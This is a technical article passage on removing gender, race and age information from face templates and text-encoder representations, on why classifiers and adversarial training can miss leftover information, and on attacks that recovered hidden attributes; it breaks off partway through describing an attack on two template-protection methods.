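# Removing unwanted information from learned representations, and testing whether it is gone

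## What it means to remove information from a representation

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called representations, which usually contain more information than the task requires. For example, the list that a face recognition network computes to identify a person also reveals the person's gender, rough age and ethnicity, although nobody trained the network to report them. Removing information from a representation means changing the list, or the network that computes it, so that nobody can read the unwanted property from the list but the list still serves its purpose. Researchers have built methods to do this for face photographs, stored face data, text and medical images. In related work, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from language models.

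Much of this work aims at privacy. For example, a company that stores face data to unlock a door does not need to know people's ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as a special category of personal data. Other researchers want to stop a classifier from using gender or race in its decisions, or to delete a concept from a model's representations to see whether the model's behaviour depends on it. In all these cases, someone has to check that the property is gone. The usual evidence is that a classifier fails to find it, but a second classifier, trained later or built differently, may still succeed.

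### From a photograph to an embedding

Each layer of a deep network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The representation, or embedding, of an input is the list that the network computes from it for use in later steps. In face recognition, the input is a cropped photograph and the embedding is the output of the last layer, which is a list of 128 numbers in FaceNet and 512 in ArcFace, two widely used networks. Training adjusts the weights so that photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.

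A recognition system stores an embedding of each enrolled person, called a template. When someone later claims to be that person, the system computes an embedding from a new photograph, measures its similarity to the template, and accepts the claim if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between strangers that the system wrongly accepts. The true match rate is the share of same-person comparisons it accepts at a stated false match rate. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measured both for an ArcFace network on IJB-C, a benchmark of 3,531 people photographed and filmed in uncontrolled conditions. The true match rate was 97.6% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and 96.3% at 1 in 10,000.

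Those figures measure the utility that a removal method puts at risk. Replacing every template with the same list of numbers would make it impossible to infer gender from them, but the system could no longer recognise anyone.

### Why identity brings other attributes with it

An attribute is a property to be hidden, such as gender, age or ethnicity. Here, "gender" and "ethnicity" mean the labels in the datasets, which are coarse. Gender typically has two values, and ethnicity has four in one common benchmark.

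Face embeddings carry gender information partly because identity implies it. Datasets usually assign each person a single gender label, so anyone who knows the identity also knows the label. Öztürk and colleagues derive a limit on every removal method from this. An embedding that identifies people perfectly cannot be independent of their gender, so removing gender completely must reduce recognition accuracy.

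Training also puts little pressure on the network to discard such attributes. The angle of the head differs between two photographs of one person, so a network that matches them must become insensitive to it, whereas sex stays the same and helps to tell people apart. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) trained two networks on identity alone and estimated, at successive points in training, how much the final layer revealed about sex, age and yaw, the left-right angle of the head. All three estimates peaked early. The estimate for yaw then fell quickly, in one network from 1.13 after 25,000 training steps to 0.59 after 200,000, while those for age and sex declined only slightly. The result for age needs some caution because most photographs of a given person came from a short period, which made age partly a clue to identity, and because the age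 labels were another network's estimates.

A representation can contain information about an attribute even when the training task does not depend on it. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to tell men from women on about 23,000 face photographs, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the first network's last layer. The second classifier was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common group, although gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data. Accuracy was nearly as high, at 60.8% to 62.0%, when the first network was trained on faces of a single race. Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. They conjecture that complex training data lead a network to learn general visual features, which are useful for many tasks besides the intended one.

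### What face templates contain

To find out whether an embedding contains information about an attribute, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the embedding. An attacker is a classifier trained to recover an attribute that someone wants hidden, and a fresh attacker is trained after the developers have finalized their removal method. Leakage is how much better the strongest tested attacker does than guessing.

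Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier predicts group membership when groups differ in size. The IJB-C dataset has 2,203 men and 1,328 women, so a classifier that always predicts "man" is right for 62% of the people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each group. This classifier scores 100% on men and 0% on women, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance level for two groups. Chance level for four groups is 25%. For classifiers that output a score, another common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a random member of a group scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

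*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), an early broad survey, tested how well 113 attribute labels could be predicted from face templates. Forty labels came from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 73 from a smaller collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with some overlap. For each dataset and each network (FaceNet and ArcFace), the team trained one classifier to predict all the labels and tested it on people outside its training data. They counted an attribute as easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all test images, and as predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half where the classifier was most confident. By that standard, 39 attributes were easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable. Hairstyle, beards and glasses were among the easiest to predict, although a face recogniser ought to ignore them.

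The counts are less reliable than they look. An older classifier produced the LFW labels, the team discarded about half of them, and 15 attributes then had too few examples to support a conclusion. The result for gender was still clear, since the classifier reached 98.4% balanced accuracy on CelebA from ArcFace templates.

Newer measurements give similar results. Öztürk and colleagues trained attack models on one dataset and tested them on different people in other datasets. The strongest reached 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for ethnicity (four groups) on untreated ArcFace templates. *FaceLinkGen* (2026), a re-evaluation of privacy-preserving face recognition, reports that faces regenerated from supposedly protected templates still showed attributes such as skin colour, age and gender.

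### Three strengths of the word "removed"

The weakest claim of removal is that one particular classifier fails to recover the information. That failure means little if the method was trained against the same classifier, as it may have been. Öztürk and colleagues built a variant of their own method to test this. The classifier trained alongside the method predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy, close to chance. A newly trained classifier reached at least 62.2% on templates from the same models.

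Guardedness is a stronger claim because it concerns every classifier in a family, so a proof of it also covers classifiers that nobody has trained yet. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines it through log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct answer. The baseline is the best constant guess, which ignores the representation and gives each group a probability equal to its frequency. A representation is guarded against a family if no classifier in the family achieves a lower log loss than this baseline, or if any improvement is within a small stated tolerance. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) extends the definition to other loss functions. Linear guardedness is guardedness against linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation.

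Statistical independence is the strongest of the claims. Write C for the attribute and R for the representation. They are independent if the representations of every group follow the same distribution, so that seeing R tells nobody anything about C. Information theory expresses this with the mutual information

I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R).

The entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about the attribute C before seeing the representation R, which is one bit for two equally common groups. H(C|R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing R, and the mutual information is the difference between the two. If it is zero, no classifier of any size, trained on any amount of data, can use R to predict the attribute better than it could without R. A face recognition system that still works cannot reach zero, because identity determines gender. In other tasks the permitted label is only correlated with the attribute,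 and a more sensible target is low conditional leakage, which is the information R contains about the attribute beyond what the task label already provides.

Guardedness can fall far short of independence. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues (2020) give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans even though a reader with limited computing power can extract nothing from it. They therefore measure only the information that a stated family of predictors can use, and Ravfogel and colleagues build guardedness on this measure.

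### What an attacker's score proves

Nobody can compute the mutual information between face templates and gender exactly, since that would require the true distribution of templates. An attacker supplies a bound from one side. Let q(C|R) be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct value of the attribute. Its expected log loss splits into two parts:

expected log loss = H(C|R) + average divergence of q from the true probabilities.

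The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the attacker falls short of the best possible predictor, and it is never negative. The log loss is therefore at least H(C|R). Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives

I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − expected log loss of the attacker.

If an attacker's log loss on new data is clearly below H(C), the representation contains information about the attribute, and the difference is a minimum for how much. If the log loss equals H(C), we learn only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is true of any representation, so the attribute may be absent or the attacker may be bad at predicting it.

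Fano's inequality gives a similar bound from accuracy. For two groups given equal weight, a balanced accuracy b above 50% implies at least 1 − h(b) bits of information, where h(b) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability b. The bound is zero at 50%. The 96.0% for gender on untreated templates implies at least 0.76 bits out of a possible 1. The fresh attacker's 62.2% implies at least about 0.04 bits, which is small but enough to refute a claim of independence.

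Terhörst and colleagues list the reasons why a classifier might fail: the pattern does not exist, it is too complex for the classifier, or the training data are too few or unsuitable. A shortage of data probably explains one of their own results. They predicted gender from ArcFace templates with 98.4% accuracy on CelebA but only 83.9% on the much smaller LFW set, where FaceNet templates still gave 98.3%. They expected the ArcFace figure to rise with more data. A classifier can also fail because it was trained carelessly. Öztürk and colleagues had one set of templates that all pointed in nearly the same direction. A deep attacker trained on them without rescaling its inputs or weighting the groups equally assigned every test image to the majority group. Attackers trained with both precautions recovered gender.

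Researchers who study language models long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Many preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task by itself, so its results would reveal little about the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derived the bound above for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and concluded instead that the best-performing probe always gives the tightest estimate, however complex it is. The argument for simple probes has some merit when studying how a network organises what it encodes, but almost none when testing a privacy claim, because an outsider who wants to know someone's ethnicity can use the most powerful classifier available.

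Some researchers, including Dhar and colleagues, use a neural network to estimate mutual information directly instead of reporting a probe's accuracy. *AttriBE* (2026), a study of whole-body embeddings, adopts the same estimator because probe accuracy is only an indirect measure of dependence. The estimator detects more kinds of dependence than a probe does, but it also gives only a lower bound, so a low estimate is no better proof that the information is gone than an attacker's failure to recover it.

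An attacker's success also needs checking. If the same person appears in both the attacker's training data and the test data, the attacker can match the two templates and copy the label, so fair tests use different people in each set. Taking the best of several noisy scores also raises the result, so Öztürk and colleagues call any score up to 52.5% for gender "near chance".

### An example with three values

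These notions can differ even when the representation is a single number x. In one example, half the people have attribute 0 and x = 0. The other half have attribute 1, and their x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The rule "answer 1 if |x| > 0.5, and 0 otherwise" is always right, so the representation contains the full bit of information about the attribute.

A linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing about the group from x. It computes a score wx + b and turns it into a probability. Raising w improves the predictions for people at +1 and worsens them equally for those at −1, and the log loss is lowest at w = 0, where the classifier gives both answers a probability of one half. This happens because x averages zero in both groups. Belrose and colleagues prove that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when the group averages are equal.

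A linear classifier finds nothing when measured by log loss and similar losses, but it can still beat chance on accuracy. The linear rule "answer 1 if x > 0.5" is right for everyone with attribute 0 and for half of those with attribute 1, a balanced accuracy of 75%. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the correct answer a probability just above one half has perfect accuracy, yet its log loss is almost as high as that of a guess. They therefore propose a separate definition of guardedness based on accuracy. In the same example, the AUROC with x as the score is exactly 0.5, because people with attribute 1 rank above those with attribute 0 half of the time and below them the other half.

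| Attacker | Balanced accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Information proved (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on log loss | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Answers 1 if x is above 0.5 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Answers 1 if x is more than 0.5 away from zero | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The log losses for the two rules assume that each answer comes with the probability that minimizes the loss. For example, when x is 0.5 or less, one person in three has attribute 1, so the probability given for attribute 1 is 1/3.

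All three rows describe the same representation, but someone who ran only the attacker in the top row would report that the attribute was gone. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information. Further processing can make hidden information usable again. Replacing x with |x| adds no information, since processing data never can, but it lets a linear classifier predict the attribute perfectly. A guarantee that linear classifiers will fail therefore does little to limit what a later nonlinear layer could recover.

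### Hiding an attribute and removing knowledge

With embeddings, the operator keeps the network and the photographs, and outsiders get only the lists of numbers. Outsiders may have stolen a database of templates, received one from a partner, or set up a legitimate service that processes embeddings. Some systems, for example, compute the early layers on a user's phone and send the resulting embedding to the cloud, which computes the rest. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) describes a cloud provider that receives an embedding for face recognition and can learn several other things about the user from it. It proposes encrypting templates in a way that still allows them to be compared. Encryption hides the information but doesn't remove it, so the protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret.

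According to Song and Shmatikov, such an outsider needs the embedding, some labelled examples of their own, and a way to run those examples through the same network. The outsider trains a classifier on the resulting pairs of embeddings and labels, then applies it to the original embedding. Anyone who holds the released embeddings can do this at any time, including years later with better classifiers, but cannot change how the network computes them.

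If a model's weights are public or stolen, an outsider can read every internal layer and train the network further. Song and Shmatikov tested this by cutting a trained network at an inner layer, attaching a new classifier and training the result on a small new dataset. This turned a network built to tell men from women into one that recognised individuals. With a new dataset 4% of the size of the original, it beat a network trained from scratch on the same data by 15 percentage points. On medical records, with age as the target, there was no advantage.

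Unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model's weights so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability, has to withstand this second kind of access. The mutual-information bound does not apply directly, because knowledge of how to make a weapon is not a label that varies from one input to the next. The asymmetry still holds, since a model that produces the knowledge plainly has it, while one that fails to answer may still produce it if asked differently or trained a little more. Further training raises a problem that does not arise with embeddings, because it can teach a model something new as well as uncover what was already there. A relearning test therefore needs a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, like the network trained from scratch in Song and Shmatikov's experiment.

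## Training against a classifier: altered face photographs and text encoders

Many removal methods use adversarial training. While one network learns its task, a second network, called the adversary, learns to predict the unwanted attribute from the first network's output, and the first network is trained to make the adversary fail. The method is popular partly because it doesn't require knowing in advance where the attribute is in the representation. When the adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training, it is easy to mistake this for proof that the attribute is gone.

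### How the training works

An encoder turns an input X into a representation R. A task classifier predicts the permitted label Y from R, and the adversary predicts the attribute C from R. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The encoder computes R for a batch of examples that carry both labels.
2. The adversary adjusts its weights to predict C better.
3. The task classifier adjusts its weights to predict Y better.
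4. The encoder adjusts its weights in the direction that lowers the task classifier's loss and raises the adversary's.

Let t(Y|R) and q(C|R) be the probabilities that the task classifier and the adversary give to the correct answers. Song and Shmatikov write the procedure as a minimax problem, in which two sides push the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over the encoder and t, max over q, of the average of [γ log q(C|R) − log t(Y|R)].

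The constant γ sets how much hiding the attribute counts relative to the task.

In theory this removes the information itself. Like any attacker's, the adversary's log loss cannot fall below H(C|R), and the best possible adversary reaches that value. If the adversary were the best possible one at every step, the encoder would be minimizing

task loss − γ H(C|R) = task loss + γ I(C;R) − γ H(C).

H(C) depends only on the data, so an encoder that raised the log loss of an optimal adversary would reduce the mutual information between the representation R and the attribute C. A real adversary has a limited size and gets only a few updates before the encoder changes again, so its log loss is above H(C|R). The encoder can raise that loss further by making the information harder for this particular adversary to extract, without removing it from R.

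Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, train the encoder and the adversary at the same time by placing a gradient reversal layer between them. Training works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. It then moves the weights the other way to reduce the loss. The reversal layer passes R forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative constant, −λ, on the way back. The adversary gets the normal gradient and improves, while the encoder gets the reversed one and changes R so that the adversary does worse.

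Pushing the adversary's loss as high as possible has an odd side effect. When an attribute has two values, a classifier that is always wrong reveals as much as one that is always right, because an attacker can reverse its answers. One variant therefore trains the encoder to maximize the entropy of the adversary's output,

−Σ q(c|R) log q(c|R), summed over the possible values c.

The entropy is highest when the adversary gives every group the same probability, so training pushes the encoder to make the adversary uncertain rather than wrong. The adversary still trains on the true labels. Maximizing entropy removes the reason to overshoot, but the encoder's training signal still comes from a single adversary as it is at that point in training.

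### Photographs altered to mislead gender classifiers

In early work on photographs, which used no adversary, Othman and Ross (2014, *Privacy of Facial Soft Biometrics*) morphed one face with another, typically of the opposite gender, so that the gender cues faded as the share of the second face grew. Their preliminary experiments used one dataset, MUCT.

In *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017) retested the morphing with commercial software and compared it with their own method. Their network takes a greyscale photograph and an average male or female face, and returns an altered photograph. Its training uses two fixed networks, a gender classifier that the altered photograph should mislead and a face matcher that should still match it to the original. The method is "semi-adversarial" because it works against only the gender classifier. After training, Mirjalili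 and colleagues discarded both fixed networks and tested the altered photographs on software not used in training.

| Photographs | Gender error, original | Gender error, morphed | Gender error, semi-adversarial | True match rate, original | True match rate, semi-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.2% | 42.4% | 13.6% | not reported | not reported |
| MUCT | 5.1% | 53.9% | 25.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
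| LFW | 2.8% | 46.1% | 18.8% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| AR-face | 9.3% | 40.6% | 26.9% | 95.0% | 90.8% |

The match rates are for a false match rate of 1%. Morphing hid gender far better, but it damaged matching so badly that Mirjalili and colleagues describe the results as de-identified. The semi-adversarial photographs remained usable for recognition, and the commercial classifier still classified the gender of most of them correctly. Error increased more for IntraFace, a research program that was less accurate to begin with, rising from 16.9% to 53.8% on AR-face.

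The group then tried to make the alteration work against other classifiers. FlowSAN passes a photograph through several semi-adversarial networks in turn, which makes the result less dependent on any single gender classifier. It causes errors in unseen classifiers more reliably than one network does, but it also changes the picture more visibly.

Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2020), in *PrivacyNet*, extended the approach to race and age and let the user choose which attributes to hide. The generator receives a photograph and a set of target labels, and learns to produce a realistic face that an attribute classifier gives those labels and a matcher still recognises. They tested it with three gender classifiers (a commercial one, IntraFace and AFFACT) and with commercial race and age predictors, none of which had been used in training. For gender and race they reported the equal error rate,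 which is the error at the threshold where both groups are misclassified equally often. Chance is 50%. On photographs altered to hide gender, the commercial classifier's error rose to between 20% and 40%, and the errors of IntraFace and AFFACT passed 60%. Race was harder to hide. The error rose from about 1% to about 20% on two datasets and to only about 10% on two others. Age estimates were off by about 15 to 20 years when the target label was "old", compared with about 5 years normally, but a middle-aged target made little difference. Matching accuracy stayed close to its level on the original photographs.

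An equal error rate above 60% gives worse protection than one of 50%, because someone who knows that a photograph has been through PrivacyNet can reverse the classifier's answer and be right more than 60% of the time.

The "unseen" classifiers used to test PrivacyNet were new to it, but they were ordinary classifiers that nobody had adapted to altered photographs. The classifiers that guided the training weren't trained on such photographs either. The semi-adversarial network used a frozen one, and PrivacyNet's learned the true attributes from unaltered faces only. A fresh attacker would run the published editor on a few thousand labelled faces and train a new classifier on the output. Neither evaluation included this attack, so the results show only how well the alterations mislead existing software. That is useful against a company that analyses photographs in bulk, but the results give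 little evidence about protection from someone who targets the method.

SensitiveNets learns face embeddings meant to contain no gender or race information, and stores only those embeddings. Mirjalili and colleagues chose to alter photographs instead, partly because people cannot inspect an embedding and future recognition software may be unable to use it.

### Undoing the alteration

Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022), in *PrivacyProber*, tested how much hidden information an attacker could restore from altered photographs. On the LFW, MUCT and Adience datasets, they recovered a considerable amount regardless of which method had hidden it, although some methods resisted recovery significantly better than others.

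One of the team's recovery procedures shrinks a photograph from 224 × 224 pixels to 64 × 64, which discards most of the fine detail where these alterations tend to be. A super-resolution network trained on ordinary faces then enlarges the photograph to its original size and fills in plausible detail. An ordinary gender classifier can then identify gender from the result. The attacker does not need examples of altered photographs or to know which method altered this one.

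The same procedure can detect altered photographs. If restoring a photograph sharply changes the gender prediction, the photograph was probably altered. In related work, the team tested this on two methods that add faint noise and on two versions of FlowSAN. The detector separated altered from untouched photographs with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 on LFW and MUCT. On Adience, whose pictures are of poorer quality, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, partly because restoration also improves blurred but genuine photographs. A different detector, trained on FlowSAN pictures from LFW, reached an AUROC of 1.00 for both versions of FlowSAN on all three datasets. Detection matters because these alterations protect people only while others process the photographs as usual, and anyone who can identify the altered ones can restore them or look at them instead.

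By contrast, Wang (2020), in *Gender obfuscation through face morphing*, reports that attributes hidden by morphing were not easy to recover. Morphing may be harder to undo because it mixes in another person's features instead of adding fine detail, but the 2017 retest shows that a strong morph can also make a face harder to recognize.

*Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2020) proposed a stricter standard, which assumes that the attacker knows the protection method and adapts to it. *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments* (Rot, Križaj and colleagues, 2024) combines separate segments of faces into a realistic picture, because earlier methods often spoiled the image for human viewers. *Invisible Face: Rethinking Facial Attribute Privacy in Social Media Photo Sharing* (2025) examined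 tools that people can use before posting pictures online and found that they may hide a person's identity without protecting their attributes.

### Text encoders that passed their own test

The clearest test of the adversary as evidence of removal comes from text. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets for two harmless tasks: predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative, and predicting whether it mentioned another user. The labels for the first task came from emojis, which they then deleted from the tweets. The attributes to hide were the author's race, gender and age group. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and choice of words, so they partly measure dialect. Every label had two values in equal numbers, so chance accuracy was 50% throughout.

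They first trained the encoders without protection and found that all three attributes leaked. They then added an adversary with gradient reversal. The adversary's accuracy soon dropped and stayed around 50% for the rest of training, as expected if the attribute had been removed. Finally, they froze each encoder and trained a new attacker on its output.

| Task and attribute | Fresh attacker, no protection | Fresh attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, no protection | Task accuracy, after adversarial training |
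|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

For race in the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0%, while an attacker with the same architecture and the same data scored 56.0%. With 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the attacker scored 59.7%.

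The method removed some of the information. In the sentiment task, it cut the attacker's margin over chance from 14.5 points to 6. For gender, the margin fell only from 10.1 points to 8.5, although judging by the adversary's score, removal had worked just as well. The attacker's accuracy on a single tweet is low, but someone with many tweets by the same author can combine the guesses.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Enlarging it from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 did not help with race. It did help with gender and age, where the attacker's accuracy was lowest at 8,000 units (55.4%) and 500 units (54.3%) respectively, but several sizes in between left more leakage. Raising the adversary's weight λ helped in some settings, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never rose above chance. The best result for race came from five adversaries with different random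 starting weights, which lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%. Two adversaries did worse than one, at 57.4%, and with ten the model could not learn the main task.

The results were more erratic when the attribute was correlated with the task, as it often is in practice. Elazar and Goldberg built a version of the data in which sentiment and race were correlated, then trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it could not succeed just by inferring race from sentiment. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without protection, 60.6% with one adversary, 70.8% with two and 58.6% with five. Larger adversaries worked less well than the standard one. The adversary's score alone would give a developer little basis for choosing between these settings.

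### Converting a censored representation back

A fresh attacker can fail too. Song and Shmatikov ran a similar experiment on photographs, text and medical records, using an attacker with the same architecture as the training adversary. They call the protected representations "censored". In their network for telling men from women, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy for race from 62.2% to 53.3%. They then designed an attack to bring the information back:

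1. The attacker trains a separate network, on labelled examples of their own, to predict the attribute. Nobody has censored this network's internal features.
2. The attacker runs the same examples through the censored encoder as well, which gives pairs of censored and uncensored representations.
3. A small converter network learns to turn each censored representation into its uncensored partner, by minimizing the squared distance between them.
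4. A classifier learns to predict the attribute from the converter's output.

| Dataset and attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Censored, direct attack | Censored, after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Places365, type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Yelp, author of a review | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |

For faces and reviews, conversion recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that censoring had removed. The converter works only from the censored representation, so the extra accuracy came from information still in that representation. The direct attacker missed this information, although it was newly trained and as large as the adversary. Relying on the direct attack would have understated the leakage for race by about six percentage points.

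Song and Shmatikov also tested censoring without an adversary, using a single objective that penalizes the information R contains about the attribute and about the input as a whole. This held up better against conversion. On Places365, the attacker reached only 2.3% directly and 3.1% after conversion, while accuracy on the main task, telling indoor from outdoor scenes, fell by 1.6 points. Accuracy fell much more in a network for recognising people in photo albums, from 77.3% to 29.6%.

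Censoring more strongly, with a larger γ, hurt performance on the main task and barely reduced leakage on two datasets. On two others, UTKFace and Yelp, it increased leakage, perhaps because the adversary's part of the loss came to dominate training.

Censoring one layer also leaves the others exposed to anyone who has the weights. Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of a gender classifier against identity, then repeated their retraining attack from an earlier layer. The retrained network was still up to 7.4 points better at recognising individuals than one trained from scratch. Lightly censoring the first layer blocked this attack but lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points. At twice that strength, it lowered accuracy by 45 points.

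### Why the adversary misses the attribute

The encoder learns about the attribute only through the adversary's gradient. Take a linear adversary that computes a score w·R + b and turns it into a probability p that the attribute is 1. The gradient of its log loss with respect to the representation is

(p − C) w.

Gradient reversal therefore moves R only along the direction w. Suppose R consists of two numbers that both reveal gender, and the adversary currently relies on the first. The encoder gets a signal to change only the first number. Once that number no longer helps predict gender, the adversary's weights shift to the second, and the encoder starts to change that one. Meanwhile, information about gender can return to the first number, especially if it helps with the task. The adversary's accuracy can stay near chance throughout, even though a classifier given time to train on a frozen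 encoder would easily predict gender.

The signal can also vanish. In the earlier example with three values, the best linear adversary has w = 0, so its gradient is zero and it does not change the encoder. Nonlinear adversaries can detect more kinds of patterns, but their gradients also reflect only the patterns they currently use.

Several checks by Elazar and Goldberg support this explanation. The attacker's success cannot be due to greater size, since the two networks were alike. The encoder also failed to remove the information from its own training tweets, so the problem was not just a failure to generalize to new ones. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets still scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the remaining 10%. Rare words seem to carry some of the remaining information. The tweets whose writers' race the attackers consistently guessed right contained rarer words than the tweets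 on which they disagreed, and a rare word's representation gets few updates during training. But when the researchers combined parts of a leaky and a well-protected encoder, most of the leakage came from the part that reads the words in sequence, not from the word representations.

Regularly restarting the adversary from random weights brought no improvement over the other methods, although it might be expected to help if the adversary failed only because it lagged behind the encoder. A restarted adversary may need longer to catch up than the schedule allowed, or lag may be only part of the cause.

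The 2026 experiments by Öztürk and colleagues showed that the gap between the two scores persists, but adversarial training remains common. *PASS* (2025) says that the state-of-the-art methods for hiding private attributes while keeping data useful are based on adversarial training. It proposes replacing each sample with a different one from which the useful attributes can still be inferred.

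## Face templates that hid gender from classifiers but not from matching

PFRNet and PE-MIU, two methods from 2020, were designed to hide gender in face templates without adversarial training. In their developers' tests, both brought gender prediction close to chance and reduced recognition accuracy only slightly. A year later, another team recovered gender from both kinds of template with a simple attack that uses the comparison function every face recognition system needs.

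### PFRNet: separating gender from identity

In *Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*, Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues (2020) train a network called PFRNet to separate the gender information in an embedding from the identity information. PFRNet is an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input as a list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. Its encoder has two branches, which both receive the same 512-number embedding. One branch produces an identity code of 496 numbers, and the other produces a gender code of 16. A decoder reconstructs the embedding from both codes. After training, the recognition system can use the identity code alone as its template.

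Training minimizes three kinds of loss. A reconstruction loss stops the encoder from simply discarding information. Another loss measures how much the identity codes of men and women differ, and a third shrinks as their gender codes move apart. To compare the identity codes, Bortolato and colleagues use moments, which are averages of powers. If z is an identity code, its moment of order α for group g is

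m_α(g) = average of z^α over the group's examples in a training batch,

where the power applies to each of the 496 numbers separately. The loss is the distance between the moments of the two groups:

L_α = ‖m_α(women) − m_α(men)‖.

Training used α = 1 and α = 2, so it pushed each number to have the same average, and the same average square, in both groups.

Bortolato and colleagues measured leakage with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Equal group averages give linear guardedness, so they tested PFRNet against the kind of attacker that fails when group averages are equal. Consistent with this, when they left out the loss on the gender code, matching only the averages scored about as well on CelebA as matching averages and squares. The score weighs the rise in gender errors against the rise in recognition errors. They nevertheless claim that PFRNet suppresses gender whatever classifier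 the attacker uses.

Moments of single numbers also don't capture the relationships between numbers. Suppose the identity code had only two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, with a = b for every man and a = −b for every woman. In both groups, each number averages 0 and its square averages 1, so the loss is zero. But the product ab is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A linear classifier can't compute this product, but many nonlinear classifiers can learn it.

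### PE-MIU: shuffling the template

*PE-MIU* (Terhörst, Riehl and colleagues, 2020) cuts each template into equal blocks, called minimum information units, and puts the blocks in a random order. A template of 512 numbers might become 32 blocks of 16. Every number is kept, but most change position. The method needs no training and no gender labels, so it isn't limited to attributes chosen in advance.

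This interferes with a classifier because a classifier relies on each position meaning the same thing in every template. A linear classifier's weights, for example, are of little use if the first number in one template corresponds to the three-hundredth in the next.

Shuffling would also ruin recognition if the system compared templates position by position. PE-MIU therefore realigns the blocks during each comparison by looking for the pairing that makes the two templates most similar. In outline, the score is

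max over pairings π of the total similarity between block i of the new template and block π(i) of the stored one.

Standard algorithms solve this kind of assignment problem without trying every order. For two photographs of the same person, the best pairing tends to match corresponding blocks, so the score is high. The system doesn't need a record of how either template was shuffled.

*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) collected the results that the two teams reported for their own methods. The equal error rate in the table is for face recognition, where the two errors are accepting a stranger and rejecting the right person.

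| Method and dataset | Gender accuracy, original | Gender accuracy, protected | Equal error rate, original | Equal error rate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet, CelebA | 98.2% | 56.5% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| PFRNet, LFW | 95.1% | 58.6% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| PFRNet, Adience | 85.5% | 49.8% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| PE-MIU, LFW | 89.5% | 50.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| PE-MIU, Adience | 89.8% | 44.7% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
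| PE-MIU, ColorFeret | 97.6% | 51.9% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Terhörst, Riehl and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the mechanism and adapted to it. They report that in every scenario they tried, PE-MIU suppressed attributes far more than earlier methods.

### Letting the closest matches vote

Osorio-Roig and colleagues were suspicious of these results because hiding attributes in photographs usually makes recognition worse, whereas the template methods seemed to hide gender almost for free. Their attack has four steps:

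1. The attacker collects labelled photographs of other people, one per person, with about as many men as women.
2. The attacker runs the protection method on these photographs.
3. The attacker compares the stolen template with each of the resulting templates, using the protected system's own comparison function.
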